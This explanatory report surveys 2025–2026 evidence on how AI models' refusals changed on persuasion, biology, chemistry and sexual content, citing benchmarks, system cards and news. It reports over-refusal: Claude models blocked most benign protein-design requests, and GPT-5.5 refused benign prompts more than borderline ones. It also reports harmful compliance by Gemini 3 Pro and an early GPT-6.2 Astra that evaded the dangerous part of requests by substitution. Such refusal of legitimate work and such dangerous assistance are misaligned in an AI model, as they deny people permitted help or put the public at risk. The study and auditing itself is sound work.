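By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with less than 10% of requests on those topics. They also refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on those four subjects.

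Gemini 3 Pro's compliance depended much more on its reasoning setting than on pressure in the prompt. The standard instruction describes the exercise as a research study and tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. When Kowal and colleagues removed both sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time, so they explain only a small part of the result. Its compliance rate was about 90% at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both.

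The jump does not amount to a trend at Google either. Compliance had risen and fallen across successive Gemini Pro versions since March 2025, with no overall direction. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, attempted persuasion less often than Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 2.0 Flash had complied nearly every time. In its own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google also found the model more likely to try to manipulate people than earlier models were. Google saw no evidence that the model manipulated people more effectively, but Kowal and colleagues point out that the test had too few data points to tell.

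The failure occurred on subjects as different as terrorism and child abuse, which suggests that Gemini's training had neglected a type of task more than a type of harm. Another test from the same winter supports this reading. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on SORRY-Bench, the refusal test that Li and colleagues also drew on. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to 88% of the benchmark's 440 prompts. If a developer published only that figure, a reader could reasonably take the model to be fairly strict and miss its failure on requests such as recruiting for a terrorist group.

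### Do model families keep their habits?

Gemini's swings fit poorly with the conclusion of *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) that refusal behavior is more stable within a family of models than between families. The audit covered 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The prompts came from four public datasets. OR-Bench and XSTest check whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, ToxiGen contains hate speech, and BOLD consists mostly of harmless prompts about demographic groups. Two of the audited models, one Llama and one Qwen, also judged more than 7.1 million responses.

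The evidence that some model families behave consistently across generations comes from Llama and Qwen on the hate speech dataset. Over-refusal rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Over-refusal remained low across the Qwen models. With so few generations to compare, the difference between the two families was not statistically significant for over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). The audit included no GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok models. A family's overall rate could also stay the same even as its handling of fraud and sexual content diverged.

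The audit also found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across the 21 models (r = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but complied with 30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both (0.8% and 0.2%), and the Indian model Airavata had high rates of both (41% and 12%). A new release that refuses more harmless prompts is therefore not necessarily safer.

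*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four developers, including GPT and Claude models. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. Half the prompts included images. The researchers sent them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, and later to a successor of each, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human annotators rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

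The newer GPT and Claude models produced harmful content more often than the older ones, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models produced it slightly less often. The paper's percentage changes do not match the success rates it gives for each model, so only the direction of each change is usable.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion test, in which GPT and Claude improved, because Ford and colleagues used adversarial prompts and their measure counts any harmful content at all. The newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer flat refusals, and an annotator is more likely to find something mildly harmful in a long answer than in a refusal. A move towards safe completions could therefore raise this measure without giving users much more real help. The main results also pool the three subjects, so they can't show whether harmfulness changed differently for, say, disinformation and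 illegal activity.

### Many categories at one moment

The study by Li and colleagues tested 16 models and found non-compliance rates of 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialized advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions. Overall, the models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%. The rate for individual models ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode.

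These figures rank the categories but don't show how refusal rates have changed. Two years earlier, models might have refused 99% of violent-crime requests, or 80%. The 92% is also little evidence for or against the claim that models have become looser on sex, because that claim mainly concerns fiction and roleplay involving consenting adults, not crimes. Many people would welcome a model that answers a medical question, so a low refusal rate for specialized advice is a much weaker sign of danger.

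The results of Ma and colleagues are also a snapshot, from January 2026. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 92% of prompts and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to only 61%. Grok was much more permissive than its rivals at that point, but the study tested no earlier Grok, so it can't show whether xAI's models had become more or less permissive over time. The ranking also changed when Ma and colleagues applied 30 kinds of jailbreak, with Grok giving safe responses 46% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 41%.

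### Shared changes and local ones

The clearest change shared by OpenAI and Anthropic models is in how they decline requests. Li and colleagues found that models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 0% to 4% by early 2026. Ford and colleagues also observed a fall in flat refusals. Users who remember the older chatbots will therefore find the new ones noticeably different, even on subjects where the new ones give no more harmful help.

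Both companies also cut compliance with extreme persuasion requests to nearly zero. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose sharply in the same half-year, so the improvement probably reflects work by particular developers rather than a general effect of more capable models.

Of the other changes, the swing on sexual content and gore appears only in OpenAI's scores, and the greater leniency on illegal substances appears only in Anthropic's. None of the comparisons between generations measures adult sexual content separately, so they don't show whether other developers' models also loosened there. Anthropic's trained models did not become consistently stricter on weapons, since their handling of conversations about biological weapons got worse in one September release and better in the next.

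## Have models become stricter on biology and chemistry?

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed their most capable models with safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and some of their products now also block large areas of ordinary biology. The underlying models have changed less consistently. For example, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 helped with a dangerous task that OpenAI's previous models had always refused.

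### How a capability threshold turns into refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic first define what counts as a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines a model as having "High" biological and chemical capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic's nearest equivalent, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its next threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

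OpenAI ran many of its capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, without the usual refusals, because refusals would hide what the model could do. ChatGPT agent was better than earlier OpenAI models at finding errors in lab protocols, but it scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, it scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts. Seven outside specialists thought it could save trained researchers days of work, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

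Next, the developer decides whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached it, but treated the model as High. Its earlier models had already been close, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could together cross the threshold. Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. Its policy, described in *Activating ASL-3 protections*, requires stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for a model that reaches the threshold and also for one that Anthropic can't yet show to be far enough below it. A product can therefore become stricter because its developer is unsure how dangerous the model is.

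OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts to identify the steps at which an attacker would most need help, and sorted biological content into three main classes. The first is weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use. The second is high-risk dual-use biology, meaning help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. The third is low-risk dual-use biology, such as general scientific explanations. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

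OpenAI added two automated monitors outside the model. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user can see the answer. On a deliberately hard test set, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI tolerated these false positives because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing dangerous ones.

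False alarms can far outnumber correct blocks in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, and that a monitor blocks 84% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 84 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the conversations it blocked would be harmless.

Account enforcement happens after the conversation, when automated systems and human reviewers look for users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban these users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. To test the review process, OpenAI ran two days of its own testers' conversations through it, and its staff banned the testers' accounts.

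The last part is trusted access, which loosens the rules for approved users. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefense detailed answers to dual-use questions while still blocking help with weaponization. Anthropic similarly exempts some users from the classifiers that block answers in real time. It also uses more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards.

Models already refused plainly dangerous requests before the new safeguards. Under its earlier standard, ASL-2, Anthropic trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's older biology score was already at its maximum. The new safeguards mainly made models harder to jailbreak and limited dual-use work. In 2025, Anthropic focused on jailbreaks that could extract long chains of weapons-related instructions, and did not try to block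 single facts that anyone could look up. OpenAI's limits affected more legitimate science, because its high-risk class can include work on vaccines and medicines.

### From one product to the whole range

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and, as a precaution, classified it as High capability in biology and chemistry. Three weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary classification.

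OpenAI then extended the designation from its slower reasoning models to the ones most people use. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first fast chat model that OpenAI treated as High. By July, all three GPT-5.6 models had the designation, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

Anthropic's most drastic tightening came in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It argued that skilled attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a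 filter that allowed ordinary research would also allow some dangerous tasks.

The official level doesn't fully determine how strict a product is. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as CB-1, yet Opus 5 now answers many of the questions that Fable 5 blocks. The difference seems to depend on how close Anthropic thinks each model is to the next level.

OpenAI also tests for abilities beyond helping a novice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic scientists who tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel threats.

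### Early evidence that behavior changed

A High designation doesn't show that a model refuses more, but the ChatGPT agent card allows a rough comparison because OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent alongside o4-mini, which it did not treat as High. On difficult prompts from testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.1% for o4-mini to 12.1% for ChatGPT agent. On a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic, it fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. Neither test included the outer monitors.

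The testers wrote their prompts while attacking ChatGPT agent, which should have made the test harder for that model than for o4-mini. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the two models differ in more than their biology training. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's severe biology prompts, which also suggests that the trained models themselves have become stricter.

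OpenAI also checked whether the finished product helped novices. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about creating dangerous biological agents. They used ordinary resources such as search engines for both, and ChatGPT agent for only one. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it. These results are good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one remains possible. Because the participants used a version with safeguards, it is also unclear how much the results reflect refusals and how much they reflect the limits of the model's knowledge.

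### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design and related computing tasks. The prompts are in 47 groups of three, and each group sets the same task for three different targets. The benign target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline target comes from an organism that requires a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use target is a toxin, or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. If a model refuses only the dual-use version, the target must have caused the refusal.

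The researchers gave each model each prompt five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three other language models judged the answers. An answer counts as a strict refusal if the model declines the task outright or switches to a different or narrower one.

Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Llama was an older, open model included for comparison, but DeepSeek V3.2's rate was also low, at 0.6%. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that American and Asian models differed as groups, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

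The researchers also used 15 control prompts to check whether the models would refuse when they clearly should. These prompts, whose wording is unpublished, ask for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers expected a well-trained model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts.

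The control set shows which models can recognize an obvious danger, but a model could pass it by refusing everything. To measure how well models tell the levels of risk apart, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 if a model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in the study but barely distinguished between the two kinds of prompt. It refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones, so its J is 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. The last column of the table shows J calculated with the control set in place of the dual-use prompts.

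| Model | All prompts refused | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Control set | J, dual-use | J, control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
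| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Grok 4.20 had the best score on both versions, though it ranked seventh by refusal rate. GPT-5.5 refused more benign prompts than borderline ones, which suggests that its refusals were not based on a careful judgment of risk.

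Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores poorly on one version of J and extremely well on the other. Which version to use depends on whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts. These prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Someone who thinks the public should get such help would prefer Gemini's behavior to Grok's. Weidener and colleagues' main measure counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, but no biosafety expert reviewed the prompts individually to decide which ones a model should refuse.

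The strict refusal rate also doesn't count partial help. Gemini gave hedged or incomplete answers to 64% of the dual-use prompts. The study did not grade the content of these answers, so they could include both good safe completions and usable instructions with a warning attached. GPT-5.5 refused 88% of the same prompts and gave partial help with only 7%, even though OpenAI trains its models to give safe completions.

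### A jump between two Claude models

RefusalBench also includes three successive versions of Claude Opus, so it can show change over time. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved almost identically. Counting a prompt as refused if the model refused it in most of the five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had answered, and answered none that its predecessor had refused. In the paired test that OpenAI uses for its own category scores, a split of 23 to 0 gives:

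p = 2 × (1/2)^23 ≈ 0.0000002

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But 21 of the 23 prompts were benign and the other two were borderline. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so refusals of those could not increase. Almost all the added refusals were of requests about ordinary human proteins, and J dropped from 0.667 to 0.234.

Opus 4.8 partly reversed the increase in refusals. It refused 57% of benign prompts, compared with 77% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for Opus 4.6, according to the study's online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Two of the three judging models had changed by then, but this probably had little effect on Claude's results because most of its refusals appear to be blocks that need no judging.

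All of these models came out after Anthropic introduced ASL-3, so the study has no Claude model from before then to compare them with. It can show that strictness kept changing under the new safeguards, but not how much introducing them changed it.

### Which layer refuses?

The Claude results may reflect Anthropic's filters more than its trained models. On the control set, every Claude refusal was a content-filter block. On the main set, the judges attributed 99.8% of Claude's refusals to safety policy, which suggests a few standard messages more than case-by-case reasoning. Claude's refusals also changed little when the researchers altered the instructions given to the model. In a smaller test with four alternative instructions, the overall refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other developers' models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

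After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Claude as for the other models. The estimate is rough (95% interval about 6 to 78) because the analysis covered only 18 models. They attribute the difference to Anthropic's service as a whole, since an outside user can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or its filters.

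Testers who work with a developer before release can separate a model's own refusals from blocking by outside classifiers. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risk, had early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with OpenAI's outside classifiers switched off, an early version refused 2.1% of requests in one high-risk class, close to the 0% for a special version with no biological safeguards. Previous pre-release models had refused 100% under the same conditions.

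Sometimes the early version replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio warned that the same help could still work for the dangerous original. A grader who judges dual-use answers by whether they contain forbidden material might therefore mistake a dangerous method for a safe completion when the example is harmless.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test with the classifiers still off, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. In the versions with full production safeguards, the outside classifiers had blocked every request throughout.

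An ordinary user would have seen the same result from all of these production versions. Behind the filters, though, the model's own refusal rate fell from 100% for earlier models to about 2%, then returned to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on SecureBio's biology tests were mixed compared with those of GPT-6 Astra, so the model had not suddenly become more capable. The finding shows that consistent refusals by a product are poor evidence that the underlying model refuses consistently. It covers only one kind of task, so it does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less strict on biology in general.

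The model's own refusals still matter when classifiers are in place, because attackers may find a way past the classifiers and developers sometimes switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the early version would have had almost nothing left to stop this kind of request.

In August 2026, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by changing the classifiers around the model. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifiers' rules with expert advice, then retrained the classifiers on them. Dual-use questions that were still blocked went to Opus 5, and the classifiers also blocked some low-risk questions because of a safety margin.

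### The cost to researchers

Claude's refusal rate in RefusalBench depended heavily on the type of work, even when the target was a harmless human protein. The four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They also refused every request to make a protein more stable, although that category had only three prompts. Weidener and colleagues think the models refused more often when someone could put the answer to use more directly, which would mean that the requests most useful to a laboratory are also the most likely to be refused.

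Automated research makes the problem worse because software now often passes the output of one step to the next without a scientist in between. If each of ten steps had an independent 10% chance of refusal, about 35% of runs would finish (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Real refusals tend to cluster on particular topics, so they would block some projects at the start and leave others largely unaffected. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design tools in which three of six frontier models refused every task.

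OpenAI said from the start that it considered ChatGPT agent more likely to refuse safe requests than to give out dangerous information. Its expert testers flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious in safe biological conversations. Developers now offer vetted researchers separate access with looser limits.

At Anthropic, this access is still limited. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offers laboratories research plans and credits, but restricts biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models for now. Fable models still block professional work in biology and drug development. Anthropic is working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Other researchers in these fields must rely on Opus models, which may still refuse much harmless work. Opus 4.8, the latest Opus model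 in RefusalBench, refused more than half of the benign prompts.

OpenAI has gone further by training a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for approved life scientists. Version 5.5 came out in June 2026 and now has a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes version 5.5 as a version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training. OpenAI taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help with biological weapons. OpenAI blocks answers in real time on its widely available models, but not on this one.

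OpenAI's main safeguard is controlling who can use the model. Before approving an organization, OpenAI examines its purpose, its oversight of research and its ability to restrict access, and checks that non-government applicants are genuine. Customers must limit access to staff who need the model. OpenAI monitors for misuse afterwards and can withdraw a customer's access.

This arrangement makes the model's remaining refusals more important. If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gave dangerous help to an approved user, no classifier would block the answer, and OpenAI could only detect it later. A lapse like the one SecureBio found in the early GPT-6.2 Astra would be more serious in such a model than in ChatGPT. But OpenAI knows who these users are, which would deter many people from asking.

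OpenAI justifies trusted access as a way to give defenders an advantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends this access to developers working on pandemic preparedness and to selected US government and allied partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations with business agreements can apply, and a separate academic plan covers laboratories at US universities. A small research group at a university outside the US may therefore find it much harder to get help than a large company, even if its research is no more dangerous.

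### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry than on biology. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one threshold for biological and chemical risks, and their tests for it focus more on biology. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and uses the results to classify models for both risks. A model can therefore be given chemical safeguards because of its results on biological tests.

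RefusalBench covers proteins and SecureBio's refusal tests cover biology, so neither shows whether models have become stricter on chemistry. OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on medicinal chemistry, but measured how useful the model was rather than which requests it refused. Weidener and colleagues cite one older comparison closer to chemistry, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. That comparison looked at different developers at a single point in time, so it can't show a change, and drugs raise different risks from chemical weapons.

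Some chemists have certainly lost access to help, since Fable's blocks cover toxicology and drug development. But none of these tests compares how successive generations of models respond to requests about chemical weapons, so the evidence that models have become stricter in general comes from biology.

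## Have models become looser on sexual content and fiction?

Sexual content and dark fiction cover four kinds of material that are often treated as one subject: erotica between adults, graphic violence in fiction, sexual images of real people, and sexual content involving minors. In early 2025, OpenAI let its models include more sex and violence in creative writing. It later promised explicit erotica for adults, then shelved the plan. It ruled out sexual deepfakes (fabricated images of real people) and all sexual content involving minors, and in November 2026 it added penalties for users who ask for sexual content involving minors. The best-known failures on sexual images of real people came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

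### A creative exception

At the start of 2025, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was still in force. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes its rule that the model should not serve content inappropriate in a professional setting, which might include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. OpenAI added that it was exploring whether to allow such material in age-appropriate settings.

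In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) replaced the workplace standard with three levels:

| Level | What it covers | When the model may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never, even when the user supplies the text and only wants it changed |
| Restricted | Dangerous instructions, sensitive personal data | Only in some cases where the user supplies the material and wants it changed |
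| Sensitive | Erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | In suitable scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts |

The revision therefore let models handle erotica and gore in the right context. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI presented it as a commitment to let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, with guardrails against real harm.

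The creative exception is narrow. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may refuse or write the scene without explicit detail, but an explicit scene breaks the rule even though the request is for fiction.

Because both answers are acceptable, a model could go from refusing every request for a love scene to writing one every time without breaking the rule. Users would find it much more permissive, but its not_unsafe score would stay the same.

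The rule applied to text, audio and images, and neither users nor businesses building on the model could switch it off. OpenAI said many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the first Spec. It said it was looking for ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, both in ChatGPT and through the API, but ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the document around five values, including minimizing harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found them similar in practice, with the same red lines.

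### The adult mode that never arrived

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems (404 Media, *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*). He described the change as treating adult users like adults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, pointed out that OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

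The plan was limited from the start. Altman said it would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* reports that the plan would have allowed explicit text conversations for verified adults, but not explicit images, audio or video.

OpenAI missed the December date and then a first-quarter 2026 target. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors.

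OpenAI gave a milder explanation. It confirmed the hold and said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had just given for closing its video app, Sora. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Both explanations could be true, since a company short of time is more likely to drop a project that its own staff and investors dislike.

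The best-known evidence that chatbots had become looser on sex was OpenAI's announcement that it would allow adult content in ChatGPT. In September 2026, the plan still had no launch date, though OpenAI had not canceled it, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT would discuss sex education, relationships and sexual health, but could still refuse explicit requests.

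Some users thought ChatGPT was stricter than OpenAI's rules required. In late 2025, one started a thread on the company's forum titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, reporting that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content again. A model's predictions about its developer's plans are unreliable, but the broader complaint is plausible because the February 2025 Spec allowed a model to either write or refuse a love scene.

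### Should a chatbot write erotica for adults?

One argument for allowing sexual content is that adults should be free to choose what they read and write. Erotic fiction about imaginary adults has no victim in the way that fraud or a sexual deepfake does. Sex and violence are also ordinary subjects for novelists, so writers lose help with legitimate work when a chatbot refuses a bedroom scene. Supporters of ChatGPT's adult mode also believed that strict safeguards would have made it responsible, according to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'*.

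Opponents worry most about children. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's age prediction had an error rate above 10%. If a service had 90 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and its age check misclassified 10% of each group, it would treat 9 million adults as minors and 1 million teenagers as adults. A stricter check would let in fewer teenagers but lock out more adults.

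Asking adults for proof of age would reduce both errors, but adults would lose some privacy. Just asking users their age would not work, because teenagers can lie. Even a reliable check at sign-up can fail later if a parent and child share an account, a problem that A Crítica also mentions. ChatGPT operates in many countries with different laws on privacy and child protection, so a single solution may not comply with all of them.

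Critics also feared that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments in adults, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can adapt to one person over months of conversation, so the argument for adult fiction applies better to a request for a short story than to a continuing sexual relationship with a character that the model plays.

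However, people can also become attached to a chatbot that never writes anything explicit, so a ban on erotica would remove only one possible cause of dependence. The extent to which sexual content increases dependence is an empirical question, close to the one OpenAI said it wanted to research.

In OpenAI's tests, its models' scores on adult sexual content and on sexual content involving minors fell almost in step in spring 2026 and recovered together in May. This does not show that leniency about adults causes leniency about minors, since one training fault could have affected both. But a developer that trained a model to write erotica would need to check very carefully that it still refused requests involving children, including requests that left a character's age vague.

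### What the model writes and what ChatGPT shows

The lower sexual-content scores mean that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant wrote more material that OpenAI did not want them to write. An adult mode can't explain the drop if OpenAI never launched one. A decision to permit more erotica wouldn't explain it either, because OpenAI would have changed its content policy and the newly permitted scenes would no longer have counted as failures.

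OpenAI did not remove this tendency before releasing GPT-5.5 Instant, and relied on the additional filter around the model to keep graphic erotica from ChatGPT's users. The filter and the model's training have different targets. The February 2025 rule covered erotica and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, some of which are not graphic. A coercive scene written in restrained language could therefore break the rule but pass a filter that looks for explicit detail. OpenAI described the filter's purpose in the model's system card, but published no figures for how much graphic material it missed or how much harmless romance it blocked. It is therefore unclear how much looser ChatGPT became for its users, but the change was probably smaller than the model's scores suggest.

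The fall was also much smaller when the input included an image. OpenAI tested the same Instant models on forbidden combinations of text and images. In the erotic category, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.999, the next two models scored 1.000, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.990. OpenAI described the declines in its image tests as minor, with low statistical significance. The image tests may have been easier, since the text tests used conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Still, the image results give little reason to think the model had become looser on sexual content in every setting.

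The May 2026 update then reversed the fall, most likely because OpenAI corrected a fault in training. A new policy or a more lenient grader could not have produced the difference, because OpenAI tested the model before and after the update in the same comparison. OpenAI also had no reason to lower the score on sexual content involving minors, and that score recovered too.

OpenAI's effort to cut needless caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant may also have weakened some necessary refusals. This would explain the increase in erotica, the weaker refusals involving minors and the further fall in May, without any decision to allow erotica. A less simple theory is that training for OpenAI's adult mode, which was still planned when GPT-5.3 Instant came out in early March, might have affected the public model. That would explain the increase in erotica, but not the weaker refusals involving minors or the further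 fall in May, after OpenAI had shelved the mode.

The recovery does not show whether the updated model learned to write love scenes in legitimate fiction without explicit detail or began to refuse them. Either change would improve the score, but refusals would not satisfy the novelists who complained. To distinguish between them, a test would need to include harmless romance prompts alongside the forbidden ones, just as tests of biology refusals include harmless proteins.

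### Violence in fiction

The February 2025 Spec treated extreme gore the same way as erotica, allowing a model to describe severe injuries if the context justified it. A realistic amputation in a novel set in a field hospital would presumably qualify, but a request for mutilation with no story around it would not. OpenAI tests violent roleplay separately from gore, so a knife fight in an adventure story could be acceptable under the gore policy but fail the test for violent illicit behavior if the conversation turned into real help with an attack.

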